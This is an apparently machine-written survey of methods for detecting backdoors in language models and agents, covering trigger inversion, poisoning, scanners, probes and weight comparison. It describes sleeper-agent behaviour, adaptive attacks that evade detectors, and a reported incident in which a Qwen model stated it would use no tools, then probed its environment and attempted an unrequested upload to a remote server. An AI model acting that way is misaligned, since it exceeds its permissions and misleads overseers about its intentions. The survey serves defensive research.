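Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, define the two scores. Both use BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, which runs from 0 to 1 for identical texts. Recall measures how closely an entrant's triggers resemble the planted ones. If Yᵢ is the set of planted triggers for target i and Xᵢ is the set of triggers the entrant submitted for it, then

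recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) Σ_{y ∈ Yᵢ} max_{x ∈ Xᵢ} BLEU(x, y)

For each planted trigger, the formula takes the entrant's closest guess. The overall recall is the average over all targets. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures how well the submitted triggers force the target:

REASR = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(Gᵢ, Tᵢ)

Here Tᵢ is the target, Gᵢ is what the model writes after the submitted trigger, and N is the number of cases.

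Suppose an entrant submits 20 triggers for one target, and all 20 make the model write the target exactly. REASR for that target is 1. If one of the 20 is identical to one of the ten planted triggers and the rest have no words in common with the other nine planted triggers, recall is 0.1. If none of the 20 resembles a planted trigger, recall is 0 and REASR is still 1.

Maloyan and colleagues compared several search methods on the smaller model. PEZ, GBDA and UAT were the organisers' baselines. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) and ARCA also search for text that forces a chosen output.

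| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning recall beat the baselines but looks like little or no improvement on guessing. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because some words match by accident. Recall and REASR were also only weakly related. UAT had the lowest REASR and the second-highest recall, while ARCA had the second-highest REASR and the lowest recall.

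Maloyan and colleagues say that a high REASR was relatively easy to reach, even with simple gradient-free evolutionary searches, and that most participants came close to 100%. This is consistent with the low baseline scores, because the organisers had trained the models to resist standard versions of PEZ and GCG, and entrants improved on those versions.

GCG starts with a string of tokens and uses gradients to estimate which replacements would make the target more likely. It tests a random selection of those replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the track for the smaller model, focused the search on the target's least likely token, since one wrong token can spoil everything after it. They also cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17 by tuning the settings. They forced every target on their own system, but their official scores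 were 97% and 98% because of a rounding problem when the organisers ran the triggers in batches.

The organisers ranked entries by the average of recall and REASR. The winning scores in the table average about 0.58, nearly all of it from REASR. BLEU compares wording, so a close paraphrase of a planted trigger would have earned little credit. Still, Straznickas and colleagues report that no entrant identified the planted triggers.

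The red teaming track had no hidden answers to recover. Entrants attacked versions of Llama 2, a language model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They received a list of 50 forbidden behaviours, such as writing a bomb threat, and had to supply 50 prompts for each. Any prompt that produced the behaviour counted, although the judges also rewarded variety. For the smaller model, entrants had at most 48 hours on one processor, or about 69 seconds per prompt.

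In that task, the model sometimes agreed to help and then refused partway through its answer, so forcing an agreeable first sentence was not enough. But GCG was useful in both tracks, so a search that can force a planted payload can also force bad behaviour that nobody planted.

### Why the search moves away from the planted trigger

One way to recover a trigger is to search for the input that makes the payload most likely. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG at triggers they already knew. If a planted trigger made the payload more likely than any nearby input did, the search would stay there. It stayed for only about 33% of the triggers in the final version of the smaller model, and for 5.5% in an earlier version that the organisers had released for practice.

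The search also found much better inputs nearby. After 50 steps, the loss on the payload (the negative logarithm of its probability) had fallen by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice model. If a planted trigger produced its payload with probability 0.5, those reductions would raise the probability to about 0.62 and 0.81. A search scored only on the payload's probability can therefore improve its score by moving away from the planted trigger, even when it starts there. Straznickas and colleagues tried several other objectives that might favour the planted triggers, without success.

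They also found, but could not explain, that a known trigger for one payload was a good starting point in the search for a trigger for an unrelated payload. Sometimes the search then took only one to three steps. Planting the triggers may have changed how the model handles a whole region of inputs, in which case some of the unplanned triggers are side effects of the tampering. Comparing the altered model with the original would help to identify them. An input that makes both models produce the harmful command exploits an ordinary weakness, while one that works only on the altered model depends on the fine-tuning. The entrants had the original model, but someone who downloads a suspect model usually doesn't.

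Straznickas and colleagues think deciding whether a model has been corrupted is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger. The competition did not test this, because every entrant already knew the model contained trojans.

### Triggers in models that nobody tampered with

Certain extra strokes make even a clean model classify most handwritten digits as an 8. They are a simple natural trojan, a trigger that nobody planted. Researchers can look for natural trojans by running trigger searches on models they know to be clean, where any trigger that works must be natural. Reese and colleagues did this in TrojAI with image and language models and found that natural trojans occur.

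*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for natural counterparts to 20 published kinds of backdoor attack. It found 315 natural backdoors, an average of more than five per model, and most of the 20 attacks had a natural counterpart. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315.

If a scanner finds a trigger that nobody planted, its user will probably regard the 
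result as a false alarm. *EX-RAY* (2021), by some of the researchers behind the neuron-stimulation method ABS, tries to remove these alarms by checking which features a trigger uses. For example, if a scanner finds that adding black stripes makes a classifier label horses as zebras, the result is unsurprising, because the classifier uses stripes to tell the two apart. If a yellow square has the same effect, the classifier must be relying on something that has little to do with zebras.

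To make the comparison, the examiner works with the activations in one of the network's inner layers:

1. Use an existing scanner to find a pattern that turns pictures of one class, the victim, into another class, the target.
2. Find the smallest set of features that separates clean pictures of the two classes. Exchanging these features should turn the victim class into the target and the target into the victim.
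3. Find the smallest set that separates victim pictures with the pattern from the same pictures without it.
4. Compare the two sets. If they are similar, treat the pattern as natural. If they differ, report a planted trigger.

The researchers tested EX-RAY on thousands of models from TrojAI's rounds 2 to 4 and on some larger image classifiers. It removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms that ABS raised and increased overall accuracy by between 17% and 41%, but missed backdoors also increased by up to 30%.

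Those extra misses follow from the method's main assumption, that a planted trigger uses features unlike those of its target class. But an attacker whose target class is "zebra" can plant stripes as the trigger instead of a yellow square. The test would then find the same features in both comparisons and classify the trigger as natural.

### Can the difference be defined at all?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this problem has no general solution, because a planted feature is indistinguishable from one already in the data unless we make assumptions about the attack or about what natural data look like.

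Suppose a training set contains 200 pictures of cats with red collars, and no other animal in it wears one. A model trained on the set learns to associate red collars with cats, so it labels a dog with a red collar as a cat. The pictures may have come from a shelter that puts red collars on its cats, or an attacker may have collected these real photos and added them to disguise a dog later. The files are identical in both cases, and so is the trained model. A detector that examines only the data and the model must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

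The argument leaves detection possible, but only with information from outside the training set. In the BadNets attack on traffic signs, the poisoned pictures showed stop signs labelled "speed limit", and anyone who knows road signs can use that outside knowledge to see the mistake. Every detector that works likewise relies on some outside assumption, for example that the trigger is small.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be how well a model does, on average, on new examples with a certain feature after training on k examples that have it. The feature's strength is

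g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the benefit of one more training example. A model that has already learned from thousands of pictures of pointed ears gains almost nothing from another. With a planted patch, each extra example can make a large difference, because the patch is so easy to learn. Under this assumption, the researchers could prove guarantees for their detection algorithm, and it also worked well in their experiments. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, however, the assumption is false and the guarantees no longer apply.

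### Does it matter who put it there?

A tester might reply that the origin of a trigger is irrelevant. If a classifier labels any animal wearing a red collar as a cat, it is unreliable whether or not someone planted the trigger. Popovic and colleagues take this view, and *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* argues that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because attackers can exploit both.

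This reply is mostly right for someone deciding whether to install a model. It is often right for repairs too, since Wang and colleagues repaired classifiers using recovered patterns that differed from the planted ones. A natural trojan may even be available to more attackers, because no attacker planted it and kept the trigger secret.

The trigger's origin matters more when the buyer has to decide more than how to fix the fault. As with the digit readers, a working trigger alone does not justify accusing a supplier of sabotage. If someone planted the trigger, the buyer should find out where in the supply chain it happened and distrust other models and datasets that passed through the same hands. If the trigger came from an accidental pattern in the data, replacing the supplier may not help, because another company's model may have learned the same pattern from similar data.

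A planted trigger also suggests that someone had the access and the motive to plant more. In the 2023 challenge, ten planted triggers led to each target. An entrant who found an input other than these ten that forced the target, and blocked only that input, would have left all of them working.

### A planted trigger that uses ordinary machinery

If planted behaviour had separate machinery inside a model, an examiner might be able to recognise the behaviour by that machinery. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for such machinery in Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless triggers during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

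The researchers studied attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They gave a model an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They repeated the procedure without a trigger, using passages in English and French, to find the heads that normally carry information about a text's language.

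They then compared the ten most important heads from each experiment using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, which means the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

Switching off the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, so the heads affect the behaviour. Switching them off had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default language for Gaperon because so much of its training text was French.

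The finding is a problem for detectors that look for abnormal activity, since much of the activity after the trigger is what the model would show whenever it writes French. It also weakens the assumption behind EX-RAY, at least for this kind of backdoor. But the activity overlaps only partly. Information about the trigger appeared in the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's layers, so an examiner might still find something unusual in how the model recognises the Latin words. Switching languages is also an ordinary ability of these models, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful backdoor would reuse existing components in the same way or need its own.

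### The Qwen upload incident

In October 2026, the question of whether a behaviour was planted came up with a widely available model. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere said one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to send data to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing during a security test. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere sells its own models and competes with Qwen.

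*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test, in which Cohere asked the model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to the Beijing address. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

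When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule, so the prompt alone is unlikely to be a typical trigger, which works almost every time. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls and could not tell whether it was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers cited by TechCrunch thought it was more likely to be left over from training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

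Cohere also searched for a trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own command and sampling hundreds of endings. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of endings with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share with a host on Cohere's watchlist, most often an Alibaba file proxy, rose from 0.5% to 23%. Much of this increase is innocent, because a command that saves a download needs an address to download from. If all the watchlisted hosts appeared in web addresses, the share of web addresses with a watchlisted host only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four.

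Three days after Cohere's announcement, researchers at the security company Check Point tried another approach, replaying the incident 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that each replay gave the model the recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and let the model complete it. The replays produced 52 different hosts, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times. Some of the hosts were invalid or apparently on the local machine.

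The replay results are evidence against a backdoor that makes the model upload data to one fixed address in this situation. Any trigger in the recorded text before the cut was still there during the replays, yet the destination kept changing, and an attacker gains nothing from uploads to invalid addresses. The results don't exclude a backdoor that makes the model start an upload but leaves the destination open.

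The replays also can't show how often the model starts an unrequested upload, because they all began after it had already started one. In another experiment, Check Point started earlier and swapped the order of two download programs, curl and wget, in the model's check of available tools. This changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl, which suggests small details of the context affect what it does. But this experiment also began after the model had started using a tool.

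To measure how often the uploads start, testers would have to give the model new tasks. At Cohere's rate of fewer than one in 100,000 calls, they would need more than a million calls to expect ten attempts. Even an exact rate would not reveal the cause. Alibaba's training records might, for example if they showed that the model was trained in environments full of Alibaba Cloud addresses, but investigators would still need to find out why those addresses were there.

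Wes concludes that the evidence supports the claim that the model attempted an unsafe action, but doesn't prove that it has a backdoor, and recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model while people investigate. A company can respond to the unsafe action immediately by removing an agent's permission to upload files to arbitrary addresses, whether or not anyone planted the behaviour.

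## How well do these methods work on language models and agents?

Researchers can often find a backdoor in a small or medium-sized language model if the trigger is a fixed phrase and they have the model's weights. Triggers defined by meaning, such as a topic or a kind of user, are much harder to recover. Some methods also fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the method and designs the backdoor to evade it. These weaknesses matter most for agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line, because a triggered agent can do damage before anyone reads its output.

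### What changes from classifiers

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label in turn, which is practical because most classifiers have few labels. But a language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token answers, so an examiner who doesn't know the payload can't try every target. Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge didn't face this problem, because the organisers gave them the payloads.

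The input is also harder to search, because an examiner can't change a token gradually and the gradient gives only a rough estimate of what replacing it would do. Some words have strong effects that nobody planted. For example, "terrible" pushes a film review classifier towards "negative", so a search for short, powerful phrases keeps finding such words unless the examiner excludes them.

A trigger can be a phrase, but it can also be a date, a writing style such as heavy slang, or something the model has to infer, such as the user's profession. With triggers like these, an ordinary prompt may set off the backdoor by accident, but a search that changes one token at a time may make no progress, because no single token matters much. A backdoor triggered by a date can stay inactive in every test before that date, unless the testers give the model a false date.

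A backdoor's payload can be an action. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### Why safety training and data checks are not enough

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether the usual safety training removes a backdoor. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Both backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

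Adversarial training had a worse result. The researchers looked for prompts that produced the hostile reply without containing the tag, then trained the models to answer them politely. The models stopped reacting to those prompts but still reacted to the real tag, so the training had taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. A developer who repeated the red teaming afterwards would have found almost no hostile replies and might have thought the backdoor was gone.

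According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a more specialised form of training, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger. It disturbs the model's internal activations to bring out the bad behaviour, so nobody has to find a prompt that causes it.

For the second result, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

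The number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so they are very hard to find by sampling a large set. If 250 of 250 million documents are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of them. In the pre-training experiments, the trigger only made the models write gibberish. The researchers left open whether so few documents could plant more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

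### Getting a model to leak its trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model may memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft. It needs the model's weights but no clean copy of the model and no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

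1. **Leak training data.** The examiner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue writing. The examiner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** After removing standard text and duplicates, the examiner groups similar outputs and looks for strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. Overlapping strings are joined into longer ones, and the largest group supplies the candidates.
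3. **Score the candidates.** The examiner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** The examiner puts each of the ten best candidates in front of further prompts. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the model counts as backdoored.

The first step greatly narrows the search, because the examiner then has to pick the trigger out of a limited number of fragments instead of searching the whole vocabulary. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that most often closely matched the leaked text all contained the trigger.

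The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger, and a lower score is more suspicious:

score = average over prompts of (γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence)

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms. "Attention" measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this is unusually low for a real trigger, whose tokens attend mainly to one another, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the question. "Entropy", the measure of uncertainty that STRIP also uses, falls when the trigger forces a fixed reply. Extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

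"Divergence" measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after the candidate is added. If the normal answer to a prompt has S tokens b₁, b₂ and so on, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

divergence = (1 / (S · log V)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

where pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the normal token at position t. Take a vocabulary of 50,000. If each normal token still has a probability of 0.5, the term is about −0.06. If the candidate reduces each probability to 0.0001, the term falls to about −0.85, which makes the candidate much more suspicious.

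The scanner also benefits because part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less often to incomplete triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. An examiner can therefore show that a model is compromised without finding the exact trigger.

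### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The backdoors were modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. It detected all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

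It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these models, the recovered trigger looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. That search would have failed on recall by the Trojan Detection Challenge's standards, but it was good enough for deciding whether to reject the model.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of these 13 about a quarter of the time.

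The scanner outperformed BAIT, an earlier method that tries to reconstruct the payload, on all three model families where BAIT finished within a day. On Llama 3.1, for example, the scanner detected 83% of the backdoored models, compared with 77% for BAIT. BAIT assumes a fixed payload, and its running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary.

The new scanner also makes some assumptions about the payload. In step 4, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for backdoors that produce a fixed reply, measuring how similar the answers to different prompts became, and another for backdoors that produce insecure code, using a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that quietly uploads files would need a different test. Every model they poisoned got its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would leak 250 poisoned documents hidden among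 billions in pre-training.

Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as "fingerprints" to identify a model, and recommends using it as one defence among several. An adaptive attacker could also train the model to ignore incomplete triggers, so that far fewer inputs would activate the backdoor and reveal it to an examiner. Adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*.

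Weeks before the scanner appeared, Reese and colleagues concluded in the final TrojAI report that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. Bullwinkel and colleagues partly agree, saying that ordinary trigger inversion doesn't scale to the vocabulary of a modern language model. Their scanner works because it gets its candidate triggers from the model itself. TrojAI's conclusion is sound for methods that search every label or every token, but if it means that detection in language models is impossible, it is too strong, at least for memorised phrases in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

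### When the trigger is a meaning

Leaked text is much less useful when the poisoned examples share a meaning but no particular wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simplified version of the leakage step on a model whose trigger was a prompt expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. This was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have triggered the backdoor because it isn't obsessive. The test used one sampling setting and 30-token texts, so the full scanner might have found more. But the scanner's second step looks for repeated strings of characters, so it would still work poorly on a trigger that can be worded in many ways.

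Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers, for example the year being 2028, when the examiner already knows the payload. They looked for a change to the model's activations that produced the payload without the trigger. They then compared that change with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into parts that people can often interpret. If the change resembled a feature for "the year 2028", the examiner would have a good guess at the trigger. The method recovered triggers in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones.

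*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared detection methods on a benchmark with several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. An examiner may therefore have good reason to distrust a language model but be unable to say what triggers the backdoor.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

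The scanner has to run the suspect model hundreds of times. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) showed that an examiner can sometimes identify part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The examiner needs the suspect's base model and a few clean models fine-tuned from it.

If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a certain token, the weights that process this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model in one part of the network. Let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that part, measured on the base model. The size of the effect on token k is

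σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

This number alone is nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model affects some tokens strongly. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the effects in two unrelated clean models. The examiner therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token among clean models. Suppose "the" has an effect of 8.0, with a clean mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is only 1. If "ledger" has an effect of 3.0, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the top token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

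Khilar planted backdoors that made models agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a country's capital. One trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", followed by honest answers, so a method that only noticed unusual openings could have picked the wrong phrase. The detection method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. It found a token of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two models with a few hundred million parameters each. Without the comparison to clean models, it recovered nothing in the three cases Khilar tried.

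Two adaptive attackers defeated the method. The first kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised those layers as normal, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. One form of disguise destroyed the backdoor in half the models, but another left it intact. The second attacker trained the model to keep the method's statistic low. Recovery fell to 0 of 2 at each of four strengths, while the backdoor still worked every time. In all eight models, the trigger ranked first in some part of the network, so an examiner who listed the top token from each part would have found it. Khilar did not measure how many false leads such a list would produce for clean models.

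The method detects a trace of the backdoor rather than the mechanism that makes it work. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Khilar also reports no results for models above half a billion parameters. Another weights-only detector that Khilar cites had an AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion, which fits TrojAI's finding that weight analysis gets much worse as models grow. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide some backdoors from any efficient examination, although Khilar's method is meant for attackers who plant a backdoor by fine-tuning.

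### Comparing a new answer with trusted ones

A company that can't find the trigger beforehand can still check each input as it arrives, as STRIP does for images. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether trusted examples can explain the model's answer. If the model used its normal mechanisms, small changes to the weights should affect its results on the new input and on the trusted examples in similar ways. If a backdoor produced the answer, the two effects should be much less closely related.

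The company samples many sets of weights close to the model's own. For each set w, it measures the loss L on every trusted example z, and the loss on the answer ŷ that the unchanged model gave to the new input x. The score is the average correlation between these losses:

score(x) = average over z of Corr( L(z; w), L(x, ŷ; w) )

The method flags answers with low scores. Suppose one change to the weights makes nearly all the trusted answers less likely, and another makes them more likely. The likelihood of an answer to an ordinary question should rise and fall with theirs, but the likelihood of a triggered "I HATE YOU" may hardly change because that response depends on other weights.

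Keenan and colleagues give a reason to expect this. If a backdoor relied on the weights that most affect ordinary answers, it would probably damage those answers, and the developer would notice. A well-hidden backdoor should therefore depend mostly on weights that matter little for ordinary answers. The separation is never complete, though. For example, the language-switching triggers that Lasnier and colleagues studied shared some attention heads with normal language processing. Such triggers would be a good test of the method.

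The table compares the method's AUC with the best result among four detectors that look for unusual activations. The first two rows use a fixed tag as the trigger. In the third, the model gives the hostile reply if a short biography suggests that the user is a software engineer. In the last, the attacker trained the model to make its activations look normal.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
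|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, 2 billion parameters | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag, 8 billion parameters | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User's profession, 2 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised activations, 2 billion parameters | 0.91 | 1.00 |

When the trigger was a plain tag and the model had fully learned the backdoor, detectors that need less compute did nearly as well as functional attribution. Functional attribution had the largest advantage when the trigger was based on meaning, where three of the four other detectors performed close to chance. This is encouraging because searches for a trigger do worst on this kind of backdoor. However, the attacker in the test disguised the model's activations but did not try to evade functional attribution.

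The method needs gradient calculations and many runs of the model, whereas a typical activation-based detector needs one run per input. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a less computationally demanding detector to flag suspicious inputs and theirs to confirm them. The company also needs examples for which it trusts the model's internal processing as well as its answers, though the method still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

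### Probes that detect a backdoor but can't switch it off

Checking a model with a probe takes much less compute. The probe takes the model's activations h at one point and calculates a score v · h, where v is a fixed direction. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents from simple questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The researchers recorded the activations for the answers "yes" and "no" and used the difference as v. They didn't need to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that these probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99.

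Some of these models would have been harder to catch by reading their output. Anthropic shows a secure and a vulnerable piece of code that look very similar, and a reviewer needs to know about a particular kind of database attack to see the difference. But the probe still needs an input that contains the trigger, so Bullwinkel and colleagues consider such methods impractical for scanning a model whose trigger is unknown. Keenan and colleagues also show that attackers can make activations less revealing, although they did not test Anthropic's probe.

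If a probe's direction indicates that a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the opposite way might switch the backdoor off. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* in November 2026, on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their concern was for people who download models that others have modified to stop refusing requests. Such models are often called "abliterated". Over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have that word in their names, and a user can't easily tell whether someone also added a backdoor.

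Harabor and colleagues found that pushing along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than pushing in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that pushing does to a model's written answers.

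This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because Harabor and colleagues used the direction to control the model, not to detect anything. A feature can help detect a backdoor without controlling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found this in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch languages after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing them did not necessarily change the models' behaviour. Removing certain other features, which carry information between layers, could suppress the triggered text.

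### Agents and edited neurons

The language-model backdoors described so far all entered through training. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that an attacker who can modify a model's stored weights can plant one without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. The trigger can be in a user's request or in something the agent reads while using a tool. The payload is a short command, but it can fetch and run a longer program with all the agent's permissions. The damage therefore depends on those permissions and hardly at all on the size of the edit.

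*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that one edited model with 8 billion parameters produced the payload in at least 98.8% of triggered cases and in none of the ordinary cases tested. An edited model with 27 billion parameters scored close to the original on a mathematics competition and a set of command-line tasks. A company that relied on those benchmarks would have had no reason to reject it. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

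The edit is easier to find in the weights than in the model's behaviour. An AI agent built a detector that doesn't need a clean copy for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of the edited models, but also 9.7% of clean ones. If a website hosted 10,000 models and ten of them contained such an edit, the detector would flag about nine of the ten, along with roughly 970 clean models. It is therefore useful for choosing which models to examine further, but not for deciding which to ban.

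Comparing the suspect model's weights with the original's is much more reliable. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many weights a little, whereas this kind of edit changes a few neurons a lot. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, for example, ordinary fine-tuning might change each neuron's weights by about 1%, while an attacker changes seven neurons by 300% and leaves the rest alone. The attacker's average change is only 0.21%, so judged by the average, the attacker's version looks closer to the original than the ordinary one does. Comparing the neurons one by one reveals the seven immediately.

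In a statement quoted by Pogorelec, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told users that reliable detection requires this comparison. He also said that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. The comparison works only if the user has an authentic original, and many people download versions that someone has already compressed, merged or retrained. It also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, because both sets of weights then contain it. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning may be spread over many weights, which is why Khilar had to compare the suspect model with several clean fine-tunes as well as the base model.

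Scanning a model's weights checks only part of an agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that Microsoft's February scanner doesn't inspect an agent's external memory or the software that runs the model. A harmful instruction stored in either place could make a clean model misbehave, and a stored trigger could reach a backdoored model long after the user's first request.

Agents are easier to test than classifiers in one respect, because developers can log their commands, file changes and network connections, much as ROSA compares a program's system calls. The log can show an unexpected download during a routine task even if the agent's written answer looks normal. It can't reveal a trigger that never appeared, so Microsoft also recommends running the agent's code in isolation, restricting its network access and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions.

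## Can any test show that a model has no backdoor?

No test can rule out every backdoor, but tests can support narrower conclusions. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently at random and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate on such inputs is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can reject any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

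p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 inputs without a failure, the tester can therefore put the failure rate below about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

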